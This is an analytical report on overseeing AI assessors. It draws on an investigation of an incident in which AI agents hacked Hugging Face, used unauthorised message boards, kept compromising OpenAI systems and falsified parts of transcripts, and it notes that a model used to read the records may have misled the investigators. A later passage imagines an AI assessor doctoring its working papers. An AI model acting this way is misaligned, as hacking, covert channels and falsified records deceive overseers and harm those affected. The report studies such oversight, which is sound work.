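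Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and describes the terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the agent records they read were from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that later period as the scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

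Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, openly lists what the investigation left out. It did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Three people could not have covered all this in six days, but the omitted subjects include those OpenAI had most to answer for.

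OpenAI was more generous with evidence. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI's decision to invite the investigators back twice makes it unlikely that it wanted a superficial report.

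METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, says these credits paid for the inquiry. They covered the computing but not the investigators' time, and METR earned nothing from them. The credits threaten METR's independence less than its wider reliance on developers for access and free use of their models.

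The credits created a different problem because the investigators spent them on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on Sol to read and summarise them. They noticed no lies but couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them, and they found that it tended to accept other agents' accounts of themselves too readily. A competitor's model might have been safer, but using one would probably have required OpenAI to let confidential records leave its systems.

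OpenAI could redact any confidential information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR kept one important safeguard, a statement at the top of the report about whether OpenAI had removed anything that mattered to the report's conclusions. According to the statement, OpenAI had not, except where noted in the text.

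After feedback from OpenAI, METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, METR said that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. The report included much that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, such as the finding that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and there is no sign that METR reported anything it believed to be false. But only METR and OpenAI know how much the edits softened the wording.

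METR's concern was reasonable, because a developer that regrets inviting one investigator may not invite another, and the public would then learn less. But the footnote also shows that an unpaid assessor can feel pressure to be gentle. On the forum LessWrong, where the report was also posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't agree to it.

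### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checks on a whole company, with deep access to confidential information. In January 2026, they concluded that such auditing did not yet exist. They found that existing assessments mostly covered single models at one moment, under terms the developer could heavily influence. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell a shallow audit from a deep one.

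| Level | Typical length | What the assessor can examine | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, with some confidential information about it | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems in greater depth, internal safety documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | A near-term goal for leading developers |
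| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of the models and anything else that causes concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making, in enough depth to detect active deception | No |

The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, so an AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch honest mistakes but probably not deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR's inquiry at OpenAI is hard to place on the scale because it involved staff interviews and detailed incident records, as an AAL-2 audit would, but lasted only six days.

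The levels could discourage scope shopping, because a developer that bought a quick look at one product could no longer present it as a thorough audit. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a narrow audit of only products awaiting release would have missed it.

Several of their proposed rules on independence are also aimed at shopping:

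- Standard contract terms would stop developers from favouring whichever assessor accepts the least access.
- Assessors could widen the scope if they found something worrying, and would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without good reason.
- The lead auditor could not own shares directly in the client, and other members of the team would have to disclose theirs.
- Audit firms would keep their auditing separate from any consulting.
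- Companies could correct factual errors at set points, and the audit record would include their objections.

METR's inquiry did not meet some of these rules, because OpenAI set the dates and commented on tone as well as facts. METR would probably agree that the terms should improve, since some of its staff contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, and in its report on the four companies it called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should see.

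Brundage and colleagues thought banning fees that depend on the result was not enough. They wanted research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, before the industry becomes too large to change easily. Most of the American laws and bills described earlier go no further on payment than that ban.

### Whether the conditions for shopping hold

Frontier developers could shop for assessments now, but they would probably do it by narrowing the scope, withdrawing quietly or not inviting a strict assessor back. Switching to a more lenient assessor is more likely among ordinary AI vendors, such as companies that sell hiring software, because they have more assessors to choose from. Switching will become more attractive to frontier developers if a law requires them to obtain a favourable report from any approved assessor.

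The table applies the conditions that economic models suggest make shopping tempting.

| Condition | Frontier developers | Ordinary AI vendors |
|---|---|---|
| The client needs a pass, and any approved assessor's will do | Not yet | Sometimes |
| Satisfying a strict assessor brings no better terms | Mostly | Mostly |
| Clients know who is lenient and the public doesn't | Probably | Partly |
| Switching is cheap | Only for narrow tests | Usually |
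| Clients can hide bad results | Yes | Yes |
| Assessors face weak liability | Probably | Unclear |

Frontier developers in the United States can generally release a model without a favorable outside assessment, so a lenient assessor has little to offer them. That could change when Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and would change more under the FRONTIER Act, which would require licensed assessors to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Ordinary vendors already have customers who want a certificate or audit report before buying. New York's law requires employers to have an audit but not to get a good result, so they have more reason to choose a cheap auditor than a lenient one.

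Brundage and colleagues expect thorough audits to help developers win government contracts and get insurance. Strong developers might then choose strict assessors, as some American insurers did, but there is little sign of this so far.

Public attention gives developers some reward for using outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". But a diverse group of testers can still be lenient. Attention probably helps more when a well-known assessor is partway through an inquiry that people are following, because dropping the assessor then would look terrible. Ordinary vendors attract much less scrutiny. In New York, even trained students searching for the audits struggled to find them.

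A frontier developer that has worked with several assessors knows which are lenient, because it has seen which ones argue over redactions and which accept them. The public sees only the final reports. This knowledge is more valuable while standards are unsettled, because assessors differ on which threats to consider, how to test for them and what counts as a dangerous result. Ordinary vendors buy fewer assessments and may know less about the auditors. New York's posted reports usually name the auditor, so a vendor or a journalist could look for auditors whose clients have clean results, but the city keeps no central collection of the reports.

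The shortage of specialists is the best reason to doubt that frontier developers will switch assessors. A developer unhappy with METR would have trouble finding another team that could make sense of 1,300 very long transcripts in a few days, and deeper audits would make switching even harder.

But the assessors have few clients too. Only four companies took part in METR's pilot, so if one had left, METR would have lost a quarter of the companies it was studying. An assessor that charged fees would also lose income, a risk METR avoids by refusing them. Unlike a company facing a compulsory audit, a developer can also choose not to be assessed at all. For a narrow test, such as whether a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack, it could use another specialist or its own staff.

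Ordinary vendors can usually switch auditors easily. A bias audit of hiring software consists largely of calculations on data the client supplies, and a new auditor can learn to do them quickly.

The condition that results can be hidden clearly holds for both groups. Frontier developers can rely on confidential contracts, redactions and, in METR's pilot, the right to leave silently. New York's employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, or withhold a finished report at a small risk of a fine.

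Government testers limit how much a frontier developer can hide. If Britain's institute finds a serious flaw before release, officials will know, even if the developer commissions a more reassuring report elsewhere. However, developers take part voluntarily, and government institutes publish little about individual tests. The European Commission can test a model without the developer's agreement, which is a stronger check, at least for models sold in Europe.

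An assessor that gives its opinion for free and doesn't claim to certify anything is probably hard to sue, because an injured person would struggle to show that they were entitled to rely on the opinion. This protects small non-profits that do useful work, but it would also protect careless ones. Auditors of ordinary AI products sell a service under contract, so a client that lost a discrimination case might try to recover some of the cost from its auditor. People harmed by the product would find it harder to recover money from the auditor because they are not parties to the contract.

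### No known case of a dropped assessor

This evidence includes no case of a frontier developer dropping an assessor for being too strict. That is slightly reassuring, because the field is small and its members talk and publish a great deal, so a quarrel would be hard to keep quiet. But a developer can avoid a quarrel by letting an agreement expire, offering less access next time or never approaching the strictest assessor. The assessor may also stay silent because of a confidentiality agreement or because it hopes to be invited back.

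There have also been few opportunities for such a case to arise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that frontier developers have ended their relationships with ten assessors and that each case of shopping had a one in ten chance of becoming public. If shopping motivated 17% of these decisions, which was Lennox's estimate for American companies that dismissed their auditors, there would be an 84% chance that no case was publicly known. Shopping could therefore be as common among AI developers as it was among those companies without anyone outside the industry having heard of it.

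## Evidence on overseeing the assessors: recognition reviews, inspections and outcome measures

California's AI laws and the FRONTIER Act both rely on a government office to keep assessors honest. If that oversight works, developers would have little to gain from shopping for a lenient assessor. Evidence that such oversight works is weak for US college accreditors, whose overseers mostly review policies and procedures, and better for company auditors, whose overseers inspect individual audits.

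### Federal oversight of college accreditors

Federal reviews of accreditors had a poor reputation even apart from the ACICS decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that accreditors were no more likely to act against colleges with poor student outcomes than against those with good ones. The Department of Education's inspector general concluded that the Department might not notice an accreditor's problems in time to protect students. *Measuring the Impacts of Federal Oversight of Accreditation*, a summary by the non-profit research group Ithaka S+R, cites both findings.

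The full study, Ithaka S+R's *Overseeing the Overseers* (2022), examined two attempts at reform. The first was a 2008 law that required accreditors to monitor colleges' enrolment growth, among other things. The law also barred the Secretary of Education from setting standards for student achievement and gave colleges more freedom to define their own. Accreditors could therefore comply without requiring better results from colleges.

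The study covered one accreditor, the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC), because most of its counterparts had no historical documents online. SACSCOC's revised standards took effect in January 2012. The study compared colleges that began their reviews in 2009 or 2010, under the old standards, with those that began theirs between 2012 and 2014, and measured how much each group's results changed.

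Colleges under the new standards awarded about one more bachelor's degree a year per 100 full-time students than expected from the comparison. But the margin of error was about two degrees either way, so the true effect could have been a small fall or a useful gain. The study found no statistically significant change in associate degrees, student debt or loan repayment either. SACSCOC became about three percentage points more likely to deny a college reaffirmation at its regular review, though its total number of sanctions didn't rise. These results suggest that a weak law had little effect at one accreditor, but they provide little evidence about what a demanding law would do.

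The second attempt came in 2016, after Corinthian and ITT collapsed. NACIQI, the committee that advises the Department on recognition, started a pilot project that put graduation rates, default rates and student debt for each accreditor's colleges on a dashboard. It also began asking accreditors about these figures at public hearings, although the Department couldn't refuse to recognize an accreditor because of them alone.

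Ithaka S+R compared trends at 3,783 colleges and campuses before and after the pilot began. Graduation rates at four-year colleges had been falling by about 0.3 percentage points a year and then rose by about 0.4 points a year. At colleges with shorter programmes, they immediately rose by 1.3 points. Loan default rates fell by half a point.

The study had no comparison group because the pilot applied to all accreditors. A year earlier, the government had also launched the College Scorecard, a public website of student outcomes, and the researchers got similar results when they moved the policy's start date in their analysis to 2015. They therefore treated the results as an association. The immediate improvements are particularly hard to credit to the pilot because the graduation rate for a two-year course covers three years, so most of the students counted in 2016 had enrolled well before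 the dashboard existed.

### Seven accreditors and their data

Ithaka S+R's next study asked whether accreditors could improve results by making better use of data themselves. Childress, Pisacreta and Ward (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes*, looked at the seven accreditors that once divided the country by region. They recorded when each one first adopted any of four practices:

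- a public dashboard of its colleges' results
- public reports on those results
- a policy of comparing each college with its peers
- an internal dashboard for staff and reviewers.

They then compared colleges whose accreditor had adopted a practice with colleges whose accreditor had not yet adopted it, using data from 2014 to 2023. They adjusted for permanent differences between colleges, national changes from year to year, and factors such as enrolment, endowment and the share of students from poorer families.

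At four-year colleges, adoption was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of full-time students who returned the next year, or roughly 30 students at a college of average size. The default rate fell by 0.4 points, and graduation rates barely changed. At two-year colleges, graduation rates rose by 0.7 points, which was only marginally statistically significant, and the number of qualifications awarded fell. Childress and colleagues discounted that fall because the two groups of colleges had already been diverging before adoption. Default rates at four-year colleges had also been diverging before adoption, so the fall in defaults, the best-looking result in the study, is doubtful too.

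Adopting more of the practices didn't produce larger gains. In a version of the analysis that let the effect change over time, the improvements in retention and default rates would both vanish after about three years. Childress and colleagues concluded that publishing and comparing data has limited effect unless accreditors attach consequences to the data.

These modest results are less certain than they look, because the study had thousands of observations of colleges but very few accreditors. The main analysis left out the Higher Learning Commission, which had used internal dashboards since 2010, so there was no earlier period for comparison. Another accreditor adopted nothing until 2024. That leaves five adoptions, four of them in 2020 or later, when the pandemic disrupted colleges and a federal pause on loan payments held down defaults.

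SACSCOC's adoption date is also in doubt, because the study describes SACSCOC as having used internal dashboards since 2018 but gives 2021 in its list of dates for the analysis.

The calculation of statistical significance doesn't fully allow for this, because it accounts for the link between one college's results from year to year but treats different colleges as independent. An accreditor changes its practices for all its colleges at once, and many of them are in the same part of the country. If a regional recovery raised retention across the South in 2021, the analysis could count it as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence that dashboards work. No statistical method could do much better with only five adoptions.

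### Inspections of audit firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors check the work behind some of a firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years.

The most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, mean that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. The accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Aobdia, who compared inspectors' findings with outcomes such as later corrections to companies' accounts, also notes that inspectors can criticise poor work even when the accounts are correct. This is a considerable advantage when failures are rare, because an overseer can catch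 a careless assessor before anyone is hurt.

The effect of PCAOB inspections is hard to measure in the United States because every auditor of a listed company is subject to them. But some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in America. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't.

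Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors who were not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the PCAOB simply had access to the better auditors. The improvement appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one. Governments that keep inspectors out may differ in ways that began to matter later, but this is the best evidence here that overseeing assessors makes them stricter.

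DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, used inspection reports to examine whether American audit firms changed their behaviour after criticism. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at how auditors tested their clients' internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. The predicted chance that a firm would give a client an adverse opinion on its controls was 2.0% for a firm with relatively few deficiencies in its inspection report (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for a firm with many (the 90th percentile).

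The extra adverse opinions went to clients whose accounts did turn out to contain material errors, so the criticised firms probably weren't just being harsher to protect themselves. Fees also rose at the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that they were doing more work. The inspectors in the sample never criticised a firm for failing to give an adverse opinion, only for poor testing or evaluation, so giving more adverse opinions wouldn't have addressed their criticisms.

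The auditors did this even though adverse opinions may make clients more likely to dismiss them. Clients seem to care little about inspections. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research in which American auditors lost no significant market share after unfavourable reports. If so, inspections work mainly through the regulator's powers and the effect of a bad report on individual auditors' pay and promotion. An AI overseer shouldn't count on developers to abandon an assessor with a bad inspection record, since the developers most inclined to shop might prefer such an assessor.

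Investors appear to value the inspections more than clients do. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once their auditors were subject to inspection. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Shroff found that inspections of foreign auditors let client companies raise additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets. The effect was larger where no local regulator inspected auditors. Investors acted as though the audits were better, but neither result proves that they were.

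### How auditors respond, and how they cheat

Hanlon and Shroff surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* to find out why inspections change auditors' behaviour. About 80% agreed that auditors respond because they don't want criticism in an inspection report, and 74% agreed that they want to avoid penalties. Most of the countries' regulators can't publish findings about named firms, so they lack what inspectors see as one of their best tools.

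Most inspectors (78%) thought auditors frequently changed their procedures in response to feedback, but they were judging their own usefulness. American auditors surveyed in other research were much more critical and complained that inspections encourage them to manage impressions. Hanlon and Shroff partly checked the inspectors' answers against company accounts and found that inspections were associated with less adjustable accounting, particularly in countries where inspectors reported more training, testing and removal of weak partners.

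The same inspectors described a good deal of cheating by auditors. Only 8% said that auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection, 48% said they rarely do, and more than two in five thought it happened more often. A third said auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections, and about half said they rarely do. Inspections had less effect where inspectors thought such leaks were more common. In the best-known leak, KPMG hired some of the PCAOB's staff, obtained lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and improved the files for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

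An AI assessor would have similar opportunities. It could rewrite its notes on a test after learning that an overseer wanted to see them, or add reasons for a conclusion it had reached on a hunch. A simple defence is to have the assessor deposit dated copies of its working papers when it delivers its report.

### When the inspector may have softened

Overseers can be captured too, and inspection results are a poor guide to whether this has happened. The table illustrates this with the PCAOB's latest figures for the share of inspected audits at the six largest firms that had Part I.A deficiencies (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

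| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the Big Four (the first four in the table) fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) puts the Big Four's 2020 rate at only 12%, so the rate had been low before. The PCAOB's staff also reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

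*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a sceptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the odds of the Big Four's improvement arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. It calculated that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The post suspected that changes at the regulator explained the improvement. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. A law firm was telling auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspectors' findings.

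Firms may contest a draft report before the PCAOB publishes it, and the law keeps this process secret. The four firms' reports normally carry the same date, but this time they were dated over a span of nine weeks. The post suggests that the board probably intervened to alter findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

Enforcement also fell. The PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases in 2025 before its chair left in July and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Inspectors elsewhere did not see the same progress, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that across 52 jurisdictions the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding had risen since 2022.

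The sceptical reading is plausible, but BDO's rate fell by more percentage points than EY's, and BDO has much less political influence than the Big Four. A change in how the PCAOB chose audits for inspection could also produce a fall. Deficiency rates can't settle the question, because they depend on both the auditors' work and the inspectors' strictness. It would help to know how often companies later have to correct accounts that the inspectors passed, but finding out takes years.

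Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's new chair wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients. This might let the PCAOB inspect more audits. It would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look, so the PCAOB would be wise to keep choosing some audits at random.

### Medical device certifiers in Europe

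European medical device regulation is the clearest example of the drawbacks tighter oversight can have. Makers of higher-risk devices choose and pay a private certifier, called a notified body, whose approval lets them sell throughout the EU. In 2010, French officials discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had inspected PIP's quality system for years, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence.

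In 2013 the European Commission responded by sending joint teams, with experts from other countries, to examine certifiers alongside the national authority that had approved them. This made it harder for a certifier to benefit from a friendly authority at home. The Commission also urged certifiers to make unannounced visits to factories. A 2017 regulation made such visits compulsory, set stricter requirements for certifiers' staff and made every certifier reapply for approval.

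The number of certifiers fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 before the new regulation passed. When it took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had permission to work under it. Some had failed the tougher reviews, but others had merged, given up the work or lost their status when Britain left the EU. By 2025 the number had risen to about 50.

Meanwhile, manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that were already on sale. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals feared shortages. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Many devices therefore stayed on the market for years longer under approvals from the system that the reform was meant to replace.

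Better certifiers may still have been worth the delay. It is too early to say whether the new approvals are safer, since an implant can take a decade to fail. But the EU raised its standards for certifiers while increasing each one's workload, and a government introducing compulsory AI audits could easily do the same.

### Judging assessors by outcomes

Judging ACICS by outcomes would have been reasonable, because its colleges had poor loan repayment rates for years while officials argued over paperwork. But outcome-based oversight has three serious difficulties.

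Comparing assessors by their clients' incident rates can be misleading because some clients run riskier systems than others. For example, one AI assessor might cut its clients' yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, while another has no effect on clients whose lower-risk chatbots have a 2% chance. The second assessor would still have the better record. An overseer can adjust for the type of system, but only for differences it can measure. If it adjusts badly, good assessors will avoid risky clients, who need them most.

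Comparing each client's results before and after it joined an assessor is fairer in principle. But clients often change assessors when they are in trouble, and some would have recovered anyway, so the comparison overstates how much the new assessor helped.

Outcome measures also encourage gaming. The usual default rate for American colleges is the share of former student borrowers who default within three years of starting to repay their loans. Some colleges hired consultants who steered struggling borrowers into forbearance, which suspends payments, so that any default would come after the three years. An AI developer could similarly classify a serious incident as minor. An assessor could keep a likely accident off its record by dropping the client beforehand, unless the overseer counted the accident against whichever assessor had last approved the system.

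Outcome measures also arrive late. By the time enough students have defaulted or enough implants have ruptured to judge an assessor, the people who gave the approvals may have left, and the assessor may have got better or worse. AI systems change so quickly that a record from five years ago would describe the assessment of technology nobody still uses.

### The arithmetic of rare incidents

Even an honest and well-adjusted record provides very little information when serious incidents are rare. Suppose a strict assessor's clients have a combined average of 0.06 serious incidents a year, or about one every 17 years, while a lenient rival's clients have 0.12.

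An overseer following statistical convention would accept a 5% chance of accusing an assessor that is really as good as the strict one, and want an 80% chance of catching one that is twice as bad. If incidents happen independently, it must wait until it would expect μ incidents at the lower rate, where

μ ≈ (1.645 + 0.842 × √2)² ≈ 8

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The √2 accounts for the greater variation in a count whose average is twice as high. At 0.06 incidents a year, it would take about 130 years to reach eight expected incidents.

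Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the overseer already knows the normal rate is 0.06. An overseer that has to estimate both rates from the two assessors' records needs about 300 years of records from each.

Outcomes are more useful for catching gross leniency. If the rival's clients had ten times as many incidents, or 0.6 a year, the overseer could investigate any assessor whose clients had two or more incidents in five years. It would have an 80% chance of investigating the rival and a 4% chance of wrongly investigating the strict assessor. A rule like this is worth having, but an assessor several times as lenient as its competitors could probably avoid investigation.

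### Substitutes for waiting

An overseer can learn faster from events that are more common than disasters, such as near misses (for example, an AI agent gets out of its test environment but does no damage). If there are 50 near misses for every serious incident, the strict assessor's clients have three a year and the lenient one's have six, so the overseer could tell the two assessors apart in less than three years instead of 130.

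Overseers can count only the near misses that someone reports. If a lenient assessor's clients have six a year and report half, they will look the same as a strict assessor's clients who have three and report them all. Punishing high counts would encourage concealment. Aviation regulators partly solve this by protecting pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. Those reports are good for learning what goes wrong, but much less suitable for grading assessors. Near misses may also have different causes from catastrophes, in which case an assessor could be good at preventing one and not the other.

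Back-checks, which exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat, require honesty only from the second team. Suppose a good assessor misses a serious flaw in 10% of its assessments and a lenient one misses or ignores one in 30%. An overseer that back-checked 25 assessments from each assessor and investigated any with six or more misses would catch the lenient one 81% of the time and wrongly suspect the good one about 3% of the time. An assessor that wrote eight reports a year would take about three years to produce 25. These figures assume that the second team finds the flaws the first one missed.

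Planted flaws need about the same number of tests, but an overseer can put several into one assignment, so the results could arrive within a year. The overseer also knows the right answer, which it often doesn't with a back-check. However, it can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of, so an assessor might become excellent at finding those without getting better at noticing new ones.

For AI, back-checks seem the best basis for judging assessors, because they examine the assessor's actual work for its actual clients. Planted flaws are a good supplement where an assessor has few clients. Near-miss reports are most useful for deciding what back-checks and planted flaws should cover. An overseer could also read working papers, as the PCAOB does, but would have far fewer to read. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, which may be more than any frontier AI assessor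 will do in several years.

### Too few assessors to revoke

Revoking a lenient assessor's licence, the obvious punishment, also punishes its clients, who have to find another assessor when the others may be full. If four equally busy assessors share a market and one loses its licence, each of the others must take on a third more work. If the law requires an assessment every six months, some developers will miss the deadline through no fault of their own, and officials will have to either stop their products or waive the rule. The EU faced much the same choice over medical devices and extended the deadlines.

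The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, and few people think a regulator would close one. Assessors can work this out too. In 2005, three years after Arthur Andersen's collapse had reduced five big firms to four, prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, but they let it pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor instead of indicting it.

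A threat that officials are unlikely to carry out deters very little. If revocation would cost an assessor $100 million but officials would impose it only one time in 20, an assessor that is caught expects to lose $5 million. A $10 million penalty that officials imposed every time would deter twice as much and leave the assessor in business.

This is the main argument for graded sanctions, which begin with a sanction officials can impose without much hesitation. The PCAOB already has one like this. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. In 2026 it published parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). The inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff's survey would expect this to work, because they thought auditors greatly feared public criticism. But it works only if the overseer is willing to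 say that a fix is inadequate.

Heavier penalties can still stop short of revocation. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had collapsed after reporting €1.9 billion that probably never existed. The regulator also barred EY from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain others for two years. The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size, but the ban was more serious. It applied only to new clients, so existing ones didn't have to look for another auditor.

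An AI overseer could go through similar stages. It might first publish its criticisms, then recheck all of the assessor's work at the assessor's expense, then bar it from taking new clients or from doing the kind of assessment it had done badly. It could also suspend the individuals responsible, although even that would be noticed in a field of a few hundred specialists. It would revoke the assessor's recognition only for fraud or failure to improve.

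Some of these sanctions would still reduce scarce assessment capacity, and a ban on new clients might force a small non-profit to close, just as losing its licence might. The overseer would be in a stronger position if a replacement, such as a government institute, could take over urgent assessments for a few months. Without that backup, the largest assessors may be too important to punish, although its cost is hard to justify in a budget when it would rarely be used.

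## Evidence on rotation, cooling-off periods and limits on switching

Rotation, cooling-off periods and limits on switching restrict whom a client may hire and when. Enforcing them takes less expertise than conducting inspections, because an official can count the years an auditor has served without being able to judge its work.

### Changing the partner and changing the firm

Since 2003, US rules have required the partner who leads a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews it, to step down after five years and stay off the audit for another five, but the company can keep the same firm indefinitely. Firm rotation requires the company to hire a different firm.

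The argument for rotating partners or firms is that familiarity makes auditors less sceptical. A new partner has no friendship with the finance director and no past judgments to defend, and the outgoing partner knows that a successor will soon read the files. The drawback is lost knowledge of the client's business. Partner rotation preserves more of this knowledge because the rest of the team stays, but the firm still wants to keep the client. Firm rotation limits how long the firm has that interest, but more knowledge is lost.

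Evidence on partner rotation is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors made clients correct their draft accounts more often in an outgoing partner's last year and an incoming partner's first, which suggests that both were more careful. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using the PCAOB's data on American audits, found no decline in quality over a partner's five years and little benefit from bringing in a new partner afterwards. Five years may be too short for partners to become very familiar with their clients, or inspections may already keep American partners careful.

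### Firm rotation in Italy and the European Union

Italy has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. For most of that time, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so it had to change firms after nine years.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied Italian auditors' fees and hours from 2006 to 2009. Outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year without reducing their effort. Incoming firms charged 16% less in their first year and worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour, but they raised their fees in later years. Clients' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. The researchers concluded that rotation was costly and had no offsetting benefit.

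Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) studied an earlier period, 1985 to 2004, and reached a conclusion more favorable to rotation. They found that auditors were stricter about clients' accounting in their last three-year term, when they couldn't be reappointed. The two results are compatible, since both show better audits late in the relationship. Auditors may improve because they have learned the client's business, knowledge that is lost with rotation, or because the time limit makes them stricter by leaving them no renewal to protect.

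The evidence from Spain is less encouraging. Spain introduced a nine-year limit on auditor tenure in the late 1980s but abolished it in 1995, before it had forced many companies to change auditors. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found that Spanish auditors were no more likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive while the rule was in force than after it ended. However, companies expected the rule to be abolished, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a rule they expect to last.

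A 2014 EU regulation that took effect in 2016 requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, normally after ten years. A country can allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years. Researchers have trouble isolating the effect of rotation because the same reform restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to clients and required more informative audit reports. Countries also chose different limits, and transitional rules let many long relationships continue until 2020 or 2023.

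### Why the United States kept to partner rotation

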